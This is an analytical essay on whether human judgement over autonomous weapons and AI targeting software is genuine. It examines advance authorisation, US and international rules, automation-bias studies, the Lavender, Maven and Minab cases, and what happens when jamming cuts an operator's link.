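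The comparison is a fair challenge to the gunner, but it does not show how many mistakes the weapon would make on a mission. If an area holds 1,000 vehicles, ten of them hostile, and the 98.8% figure applies equally to both kinds, the software will pick out about ten hostile vehicles and twelve others, so more than half its targets would be wrong. The gunner would do far worse, picking out eight hostile vehicles and 198 others. If the area held only ten hostile vehicles and ten others, the software would average about one wrong vehicle every eight missions. A commander who chooses a nearly empty area therefore helps identify the targets, and a weapon that is tolerable in a desert could be disastrous in a town under the same orders.

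### Whether an earlier judgement covers a later attack

Wesley and Poynton argue that the commander who sets such limits may judge better than the operator. The commander can consult lawyers and take an afternoon to decide, while the operator may have been awake for eighteen hours, be under fire, and be looking through smoke or at a damaged video feed.

Armies already rely on judgements made in advance. An officer who orders ten minutes of shelling on an enemy position has approved the deaths of soldiers who reach it in the ninth minute. If that officer has exercised moral judgement, it is hard to see why a commander who releases an autonomous weapon against armoured vehicles for an hour has not. A commander who keeps watching and can recall the weapon also makes a new decision each time he sees a target and leaves the weapon running.

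The objection is that judging a class of targets is different from judging a member of it. A sensible commander can believe only that nearly all attacks on armoured vehicles in this area during the next hour would be justified, because a crew may try to surrender or a family may be fleeing in a captured vehicle. He could infer that a particular attack is justified if he believed that every attack would be, but he cannot infer it from the belief that nearly all would be.

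The controller in the doorway also acts on probabilities, as the commander's defenders can point out, since she might mistake a drainpipe for a launcher at sixty metres. But her estimate is about a man she can see, and she can change it when he turns round. The commander's estimate was about people he had not yet seen, and it can't change when one of them puts up his hands unless someone is watching. The shelling example shows that armies already accept some killing without individual judgement, but it doesn't remove this difference. Critics of autonomous weapons may regard it as a reason to accept no more such killing.

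The same distinction arose in September 2026, when government experts met in Geneva to finish a text on autonomous weapons. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said that a "specific group of targets" meant one that the people planning or carrying out the attack had determined themselves, such as a particular formation they had identified. He contrasted this with a class of targets from which the system chooses what to attack. A weapon that chooses within a class still fits the experts' description of an autonomous weapon. Wesley and Poynton's armoured vehicles are a class in this sense, while a column of tanks that scouts have already found would be a group.

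The chair was settling a definition. Whether it is morally enough for a commander to judge a class of targets depends on how much could turn up that would change his mind. Nothing about a missile flying towards a ship would make it right to spare the missile. A tank crew in the desert might surrender, but the commander has little else to foresee. In a town he would have to foresee drainpipes, funerals, medics and frightened people running the wrong way. He can have genuine authority over releasing a weapon there but lack the information he needs for genuine authority over a particular attack.

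### What American rules require

Four official texts and proposals deal with these questions, and they leave different amounts of room for advance judgement.

| Text | Human role | Can the judgement come before the weapon selects a target? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Yes | Pentagon policy; president ordered an update in June 2026 |
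| H.R. 9729 | Oversight, approval or a human in the loop for intentionally lethal use | Yes, where oversight is enough | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| ICRC proposals | Human judgement and control, with no autonomous attacks on people | Yes, against objects that are military by nature | Proposals for a treaty |
| Geneva experts' text | Human judgement and control, as needed to comply with the law | Disputed | Adopted in September 2026; not binding |

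The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgement, but it does not require anyone to approve each attack. The 2023 version also requires autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a timeframe and area that match the commander's intentions. If they cannot, they must stop or request further instructions. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States said that "appropriate" was a flexible word and that human judgement did not require manual control of the weapon.

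That wording may already be out of date. In a memorandum on 5 June 2026, the president ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. A week after the memorandum, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or restricted commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026).

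The military's targeting doctrine has been moving towards less direct human involvement. An April 2026 revision describes current practice as having a human in the loop who initiates actions, and future practice as using "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, which is consistent with the doctrine only if those future systems are not yet in use.

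One of two proposals in Congress, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, would bar the military from using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying*, 2026). This would turn the directive's standard into law but keep "appropriate", the word most open to interpretation. The committee approved the bill on 10 June and also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

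The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (H.R. 9729), a U.S. House bill, would require the Pentagon to identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating a use of force. For five years after enactment, a commander or operator would also have to verify targets using a second source that is "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". Because of the word "exclusively", an AI summary of a human scout's report might qualify. Missile defence and other systems that intercept incoming weapons would be exempt.

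These provisions bear on some of the six conditions. Naming the responsible people helps with answerability, and a second source would give them better information. But the bill sets no minimum decision time or training standard, and it does not protect an operator who refuses. It requires someone to be responsible for terminating an attack but does not require that person to have a working link. The sponsors' announcement, *Barrett, Beyer, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Require Human Oversight* (Office of Rep. Tom Barrett, 2026), promises "meaningful human oversight", but the word "meaningful" does not appear in the bill. An officer who watches a screen of automatic attacks without time to understand them might satisfy the bill's requirements.

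According to the official record of the U.S. House of Representatives, the bill was introduced on 16 July, the day before its sponsors announced it, and the House referred it to the Armed Services Committee. It will lapse if it does not become law before the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027.

### The Red Cross and the Geneva talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would decide many cases by the type of target, regardless of how good the human judgement was. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and those with a target profile that represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not put civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers at serious risk. It would also restrict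 the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus, by contrast, becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon detects it.

The ban would rule out a drone that autonomously attacks the man with the tube. It would permit a drone that recommends the attack to a controller, since a person then makes the decision. But the objection about classes still applies when the targets are objects, because a tank usually has people inside. An autonomous weapon that recognises tanks could kill a crew who had stopped to surrender.

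The ICRC addressed its proposals to the experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The experts had argued for years about when people must exercise control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, their chair asked whether people could do so indirectly, for instance before a system selects a target. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which does not rule out indirect control.

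The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as the chair later told a United Nations committee. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's statement that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and other states had insisted on changes that weakened the text, and the final version omits ethical considerations, along with predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those last four matter a great deal for genuine authority, because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do lacks information when he releases it, and without records an inquiry will struggle to trace its attacks to anyone.

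The report does not settle the question of timing either. Before the experts adopted it, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits a human has authorised beforehand, and not to require constant direct control at every phase. It also denied that the references to judgement and control create any new legal standard. A state that holds this view can accept the text and still release a weapon for an hour against a class of targets, as long as existing law allows it.

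The report then went to the convention's review conference, which ended in the early hours of 21 November. Countries gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The convention works by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The ICRC regretted the result. In December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, renewed the call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

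None of these texts and proposals requires the person who judges to be physically present. They address the quality of human judgement, who is responsible for it, and which targets a weapon may attack. The ICRC's proposed ban comes closest to what the presence position demands, because it would require a human to decide on each attack aimed at a person. But the controller at the command post could make that decision as lawfully as the one in the doorway.

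## How human approval becomes nominal

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that nominates and ranks targets for people to attack. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such software has escaped scrutiny because officials wrongly presume it leaves the human role intact. A reviewer who keeps the right to refuse a strike can still gradually lose the ability to use it, even if nobody intends it.

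### How a veto wears away

An officer reviewing strikes proposed by a decision-support system may be free to reject any of them, but see only the candidates that the software ranked highly and the evidence in its summaries. War on the Rocks calls this a "triage trap". The officer can take a man off the list if she doubts that he is a fighter, but she may never doubt it if the summary omits the footage that would have cleared him. A man with a tube also looks different to someone who has just read the words "probable rocket launcher", and Wood and colleagues warn of such framing effects.

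Software can also propose targets faster than people can. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, contrasts a human-led process that identifies one hundred lawful targets a year with a system that generates fifty a day, or more than 18,000 a year. He would worry about this even if every target were lawful, because armies have always spared many lawful targets only for lack of the means to attack them all.

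Suppose the system proposes 60 strikes an hour, split evenly among the four officers. Each officer has four minutes per proposal, which is enough to ask for another camera angle or call a nearby unit. Then the commander wants more strikes. If the officers spend only 20 seconds on each proposal, the four of them can handle 720 an hour, twelve times as many. Each officer can still veto a strike, but 20 seconds is only enough time to read the summary.

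Now suppose that one proposal in ten is wrong, and that officers catch 70% of the errors when they have four minutes and 10% when they have 20 seconds. These invented rates show how the length of the list and the quality of the review combine.

| Proposals | Wrong proposals | Share of errors caught | Wrong strikes approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 70% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 90 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 70% | 90 |
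| 3,000 | 300 | 10% | 270 |

With 1,000 proposals, officers who review carefully approve 30 wrongful strikes, 60 fewer than officers who hurry. If the list triples, the careful officers approve 90, as many as the hurried officers approved from the shorter list.

Agreement also becomes a habit, especially if the software is good. If an officer reviews 15 proposals an hour and one in ten is wrong, she sees a bad one about every 40 minutes. If one in a hundred is wrong, she sees a bad one about every seven hours, after approving nearly a hundred good ones. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

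Refusing can take more effort than agreeing. An approval may need one click, while a rejection opens a box for reasons and perhaps brings a call from a superior. If the explanation takes two minutes, an officer working at 20 seconds per proposal falls six proposals behind. The default also matters. People tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. This tendency favours caution when the weapon needs approval, because doing nothing prevents the strike, but not when the strike goes ahead unless an officer objects.

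### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers have tested how readily people defer to machines and how readily they reject good advice from them, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they made ten identifications of partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was well tested or still in training, and whether the advice was correct.

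People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. In a statistical model of the rounds with AI advice, the chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The differences are modest, though, and switching was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right.

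In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of all trials, including those where the advice was correct, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. For the trials with wrong advice, after adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that the public followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, even though the cadets were in no danger. Training may explain the gap, but the study cannot prove it.

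Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make excessive distrust the larger problem. But this figure greatly overstates distrust if, as the trial counts suggest, it includes people who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed with them.

Distrust of an automated system can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgement instead.

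In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross also found distrust among serving personnel. They built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike threatened many civilians. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls this "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky says they found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

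That result counts against the claim that soldiers automatically approve whatever a machine proposes. But the experiment compared trust in software with trust in human officers, and participants could have checked proposals from both too little. An experiment also cannot easily reproduce the conditions of reviewing the hundredth proposal of a night shift. And if more detail makes people more willing to approve strikes, that is an improvement only if the strikes should be approved.

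*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger deference. In the first experiment, 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. They saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, though they did not know its responses were random. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58.3% of their identifications and 61.9% of their decisions about whether to fire, and their accuracy in those cases fell to 53.8%.

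Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model real targeting. Participants were only about 55% confident in their first answers, so it was reasonable to listen to a partner they thought had made an independent assessment. They could not look at the symbols again, whereas the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. People may resist bad advice better when they can check it, though the two tasks differ in many other ways.

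Both tasks may underestimate the problem in one respect, because participants gave their own answer before hearing the machine's. An officer reviewing a target list usually sees the software's answer first.

Colleagues can provide a check, but automation may weaken that check too. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes an experiment in which flight crews given incorrect automated cues followed them more often than crews who used a paper checklist, and talked less with each other before acting. But Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* reports simulations that suggest some users may give the software's data no weight at all.

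### The Patriot crews of 2003

The American Patriot crews in Iraq faced more danger than any of these participants. The crew that shot down the British Tornado in March 2003 had about a minute to decide, according to the British inquiry. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the airspace. They had trained to recognise generic threats but not to spot false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

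On 2 April another Patriot unit fired at what its system showed as a ballistic missile. The target was a US Navy F/A-18, and its pilot, Nathan White, was killed.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the two incidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, in which an automated aid made an error and established practice favoured the automated settings. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software, so the crews had been taught some of the deference that psychologists call a bias. Such trust makes sense when a barrage of missiles leaves no time for debate, but much less when most of the aircraft overhead are friendly.

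These crews were in the field and believed they were in danger, but they saw each aircraft only as a symbol on a display. That belief gave them a strong reason to trust what the display showed.

### Lavender

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham's account of an Israeli system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that in the first weeks of the war in Gaza the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the account, the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

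One person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need almost 2,500 hours at four minutes each. If a tenth of the names were wrong, the list included about 3,700 people who should not have been on it, and checking their sex would have cleared few of them.

The Israeli military denied the account, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal requirements. An article in *JUSTICE* states the Israeli principle that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. That principle is compatible with the officers' account, because a commander can make the final decision in 20 seconds.

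Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, automation bias may not have been the main problem. But an officer under orders to approve everyone above a certain score has little more authority than one who has no time to review each case. Neither Abraham nor the Israeli military has published records of review times that would settle the disagreement.

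### Maven and the war with Iran

According to Kahn and colleagues, before the war with Iran, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. War on the Rocks divides the day by this number to get about 86 seconds per targeting decision. That figure is the average interval between strikes and doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a target. Staff had prepared targets beforehand, and if 50 reviewers had worked in parallel, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which retells a Bloomberg investigation, gives better evidence of haste. People familiar with the Pentagon's review said that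 staff had used Maven to do in minutes much of the work on target lists that used to take hours.

On that first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. A barrier and a separate entrance had divided it from the military site since 2016, ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) reports.

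The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. By 21 September it had not released the report, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. The public therefore knows about the investigation mostly through anonymous officials. In March, people briefed on the preliminary findings said that US Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

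In September, officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that many small failures had led to the strike, including the old intelligence, an order for an overwhelming air assault that left less time to finalise targets, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI. Some personnel at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Nobody from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm had reviewed the site.

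These officials alleged that people relied on Maven to catch an error and it did not. They did not say that the software malfunctioned or that AI chose the school. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be right, since people can expect a program to perform a check it was never designed to perform.

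A UN-backed fact-finding mission reported on 17 September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, because it was an indiscriminate attack. The conclusion is not binding and does not establish what part the software played.

If the officials' account is accurate, the staff made what psychologists call an error of omission, in which people fail to act because an automated system has not warned them. Kahn and colleagues could not test for this because their participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. It may be the more dangerous error at a busy headquarters, where staff can easily mistake the absence of a warning for evidence that somebody has checked. Satellite images had shown construction at the site for nearly a decade and the school operated openly, so a reviewer with time to look could have identified it from almost anywhere.

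### Restoring the ability to refuse

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval might not be enough to keep AI-enabled targeting under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The simplest remedy would be to give reviewers fewer proposals. A commander could cap them at the number the staff can examine properly and not act on the rest.

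Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany have suggested legal changes that would have a similar effect. One change would create a presumption that a strike assisted by decision-support software is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Another would permit such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" is difficult to define and that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

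Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. This would prevent some attacks that nobody would have had time to consider. But if an army applied the same minimum to a target list, one reviewer could still approve 720 proposals an hour. A longer minimum helps only if the reviewer has enough information to examine. The controller with one narrow picture could study it for four minutes and still not know whether the man is carrying a drainpipe.

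The person approving a strike needs evidence from a source other than the software. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that the most effective ways to reduce automation bias encourage people to question the output and verify it independently. At Minab, one recent satellite image might have been enough evidence if someone outside the team that proposed the target had examined it.

War on the Rocks suggests also using AI to challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. After the Minab strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that look for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies. Such tools can search more records than a human reviewer. But a tool that relies on the same outdated database may repeat its mistakes, and staff may start to treat a lack of warnings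 as proof that a target is sound.

To protect reviewers' freedom to refuse, an army could require the same short explanation for an approval as for a rejection, and stop judging reviewers by the number of targets they approve. It would have to judge them by accuracy instead, which is difficult when nobody can safely visit the site to learn who died. Airport security services also have difficulty measuring accuracy, and some insert images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. A headquarters could similarly add known false targets to the list, provided that no weapon could act on them. If the reviewers caught only 10%, the commander would know that their approval had become nominal.

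Careful review can also stop lawful strikes. Suppose the officers with four minutes reject 10% of the 900 correct proposals along with 70% of the wrong ones, while the hurried officers reject no correct proposals. The slower review would prevent 60 more wrongful strikes but also 90 lawful ones. The army is free to forgo those 90, but some of the fighters it spares may later kill soldiers or civilians. A commander can reasonably consider those deaths when deciding how many proposals to review.

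### Moving the reviewer to the front

A reviewer who moved to the front could see some things for herself, which is an important kind of independent evidence. Someone standing at the gate of the school in Minab could have seen children going in. But an army that fires cruise missiles deep into another country rarely has anyone at the target, so a rule requiring presence would effectively ban most such attacks. A recent photograph of the school could have supplied the same information.

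She might also have fewer proposals to review, because a soldier in one street does not have to consider targets across a whole country. That would help her, but headquarters could give a remote reviewer an equally short list.

The software would still decide which people to flag on her tablet, and danger might leave her less time to examine them. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* raises this problem for fighter pilots who supervise armed drones. In the rush of combat, a pilot choosing from a list of targets might not notice that the AI had wrongly tagged a civilian aircraft as a threat.

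Being near the fighting could also make her less inclined to refuse. According to a reader's summary of *Black Box Warfare* in the comments on Schneier's blog, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Soldiers who have just lost friends have more reason to want revenge. If the rules still required her to justify a rejection, she might have to do so over the radio, to comrades who believed the man with the tube was about to fire at them.

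## When communications with the weapon are cut

A remote reviewer may have good evidence, plenty of time and full freedom to refuse, but she has genuine authority only if she can stop the weapon, and for that she needs a working link. If the enemy jams the link, she cannot call off the attack even if she changes her mind. An army that wants someone to keep genuine authority must therefore put them close enough to use a connection the enemy cannot cut. This is the best practical argument for requiring physical presence. People who think location has no moral importance of its own could accept it, because presence matters here only as a means to authority.

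### How jamming breaks the link

A radio-controlled drone usually depends on receiving the pilot's commands and sending back video. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and the link fails when the noise drowns out the signal at the receiver. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance it travels. If the pilot and the jammer transmit at equal power, the noise reaching the drone is (p/j)² times as strong as the pilot's commands, where p is the drone's distance from the pilot and j its distance from the jammer.

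Suppose the pilot is ten kilometres from a target that has a jammer beside it. Halfway there, the drone receives the pilot's commands and the jammer's noise at equal strength. One kilometre from the target, the noise is 81 times as strong as the commands. If the pilot moves up to three kilometres from the target, the noise at the same point is only four times as strong. Moving closer helps, but the drone still flies away from its pilot and towards the jammer, so the link tends to fail shortly before impact. Radios that change frequency or focus their signal in one direction do better, while hills and buildings make the link worse.

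The Hornet, an attack drone that communicates through Starlink, can lose its satellite link when it turns sharply or dives steeply, according to HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. Engineers can also connect drones in a mesh network, where each aircraft relays signals for the others and a jammer has to break several paths at once. Moroziuk (2026), in *Very difficult to defeat*, reports that Russia uses such networks to strike Kyiv precisely. Even a link that nobody can jam does not protect civilians from a pilot who wants to kill them. Moroziuk also describes pilots using small drones to stalk civilians on their way to work near the front.

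### Terminal guidance

Many Ukrainian drones can finish an attack after losing contact with the pilot, using a function called target lock. HuffPost reports how Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, described it. The pilot identifies a target on the video and marks it, and software then follows the target from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it. If jamming cuts the link, the drone carries on for the last seconds of the flight.

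Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, writes in the Lieber Institute article on human control that the human contribution often ends at lock-on, "hundreds of meters from impact". At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in about eleven seconds, and a person can walk fifteen metres in that time. If passers-by enter a street at random, once a minute on average, there is about a 17% chance that at least one arrives during those eleven seconds. On a road where a vehicle comes once every four hours on average, the chance of one arriving in that time is less than one in a thousand.

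Target lock does not by itself make a drone an autonomous weapon, because a person has selected the target. The case is less clear if the drone loses sight of the target and searches for it again. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes software that does this, as well as drones that an operator guides only to an area, where they search for the target themselves. If a man the operator has marked walks behind a van and another man comes out the other side, the software may follow the wrong one, and the machine will then have selected a person the operator never marked.

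Other drones leave a much longer gap between the last human decision and the impact. The Straits Times' *On the ground with Ukraine's drone forces targeting Russia's battlefield rear* reports that Reuters journalists in eastern Ukraine watched a soldier program targets into drones on a laptop before his unit fired them from a slingshot at sites dozens of kilometres away. A drone flying 60 kilometres at 120 kilometres an hour would arrive half an hour after launch. If nobody can contact it on the way, the delay matters little when the target is an ammunition depot in a field, but a great deal when it is a lorry parked outside a shop.

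### Operators near the front

Two Ukrainian commanders give similar figures for the depth of the "kill zone", the belt where drones make movement extremely dangerous. *Kill zone on both sides of front line reaches 25 km* (Levytska, 2026) reports that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, estimated in May 2026 that it reached 25 kilometres or more on each side of the front, based on how deep drones regularly strike rather than how far they can fly. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s eastern kill zone is 25 km deep* reports that Brigadier General Yevhen Lasiichuk of the 7th Airborne Assault Corps put the depth at 20 to 25 kilometres and expected it to reach 30 by the end of the year. Both men command troops in the war, and neither figure comes from an independent survey.

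Drone operators are among the main targets in Ukraine. Rubicon, a Russian drone unit, intercepts their signals and hunts down their positions, according to Forces News. The radio link that gives a forward operator authority over the weapon can therefore reveal where she is. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade said it had lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. It does not name the brigade or say how many operators it had, so the figure is better evidence of how bad a week can be than of the usual rate of loss. A wounded operator may also wait 24 to 72 hours for evacuation. These losses weaken operators' authority over the weapon, because replacements are likely to have less experience in telling a launcher from a pipe.

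Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that the country "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". According to The Cipher Brief, he wants operators to be able to fly drones from anywhere in the country soon, and the drones to become fully autonomous eventually. Strawser's principle that commanders should not impose needless risks supports moving operators off the battlefield, provided that they can do the job as well from a distance. It doesn't support full autonomy, because removing the veto of an operator who is already safe doesn't make her any safer.

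Some Ukrainian units already control attack drones from places far from the launch site. Farrell (2026) reports in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* that the Zozulia, a heavy one-way attack drone, takes off in southern Ukraine while its operators sit in a room that could be anywhere in the country. AP (2026) visited pilots of the K-2 brigade in an office in the Kharkiv region. A separate crew launches their drones more than 200 kilometres away, then the pilots take over and fly them for up to four hours. The launch crew still has to go nearer the front, but it does not choose what the drone attacks.

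Ground robots have replaced some infantry too. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukrainian officials claim that armed robots held frontline positions for 45 days in late 2025, which they called a first in modern warfare. The robots needed reloading every 48 hours. How impressive this is depends on how hard the Russians attacked. People controlled the robots from safe locations, so it does not show that robots can hold ground without human decisions. If a jammer had cut the operators' link, nobody would have been at the position to take over.

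### Four ways to handle a lost link

An army can keep a person close enough to the weapon to use a short-range or cabled link, or program a remotely operated weapon to abort if it loses contact. It can also let the weapon finish an attack on a target that a person has chosen, or set limits before launch and leave the remaining decisions to the weapon.

| Arrangement | Who can refuse late in the attack | What that person knows | Who is in danger | If a civilian enters the scene |
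|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward operator with a cable | The operator, almost until impact | What the camera shows, and what nearby troops report | The operator and her crew | She can steer away |
| Remote operator, weapon aborts without a link | The operator while the link lasts; then the attack stops | What the camera shows until contact fails | The launch crew, and troops who needed the strike | She can abort, and a lost link has the same effect |
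| Human choice, then machine guidance | Nobody once the link fails | The scene at the moment contact failed | The launch crew, and anyone near the target | The drone continues |
| Limits on area, time and target type | Nobody after launch, unless a link survives | The area as someone last surveyed it | Anyone in the area who resembles a target or is near one | The drone may attack the civilian, or a target nearby |

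Fibre-optic drones unreel a thin cable behind them and give off no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that they make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable's weight means the drone has a shorter range and must carry a smaller warhead. The radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov expected a Russian version to reach targets up to 20 kilometres away, according to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington. A pilot that close to the target is usually inside a zone that is 25 kilometres deep on each side.

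The pilot is therefore in danger but may be fifteen kilometres from the man with the tube, watching him through a camera. She has none of the direct perception that advocates of presence value, and she could not call out to him. An army could also leave the cable's ground station near the front and connect it to a pilot elsewhere, although the enemy might then cut that second connection. Jamming is a reason to place the connection near the front, but a person has to be there with it only if no reliable link leads back.

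The abort rule keeps authority with a remote operator by treating lost contact as a refusal, but it also means that some attacks are missed. If jamming stopped four attacks in ten at random, an army would need about 167 launches to complete 100. The cheapest attack drones cost about $400, according to The Cipher Brief, so even if every aborted drone were lost, the extra 67 would cost around $27,000. But jamming is rarely random. An enemy who knew the rule could put a jammer beside anything worth protecting, and every drone sent there would turn away. A drone that aborts also needs somewhere safe to go, because if it crashed in the next street while still armed, it would endanger people there instead.

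The K-2 pilots' experience shows that a remote operator needs more than a working link to refuse freely. A whiteboard in their office tracks a competition between ten crews, and when AP visited, the record was 17 consecutive hits. After one miss, the brigade commander called the crew and asked whether they were drunk. A pilot who breaks off an attack because she is unsure about a lorry may worry that her colleagues will count it as a miss. Some of the pilots also grew up in the occupied towns they now search, an advantage most remote operators lack.

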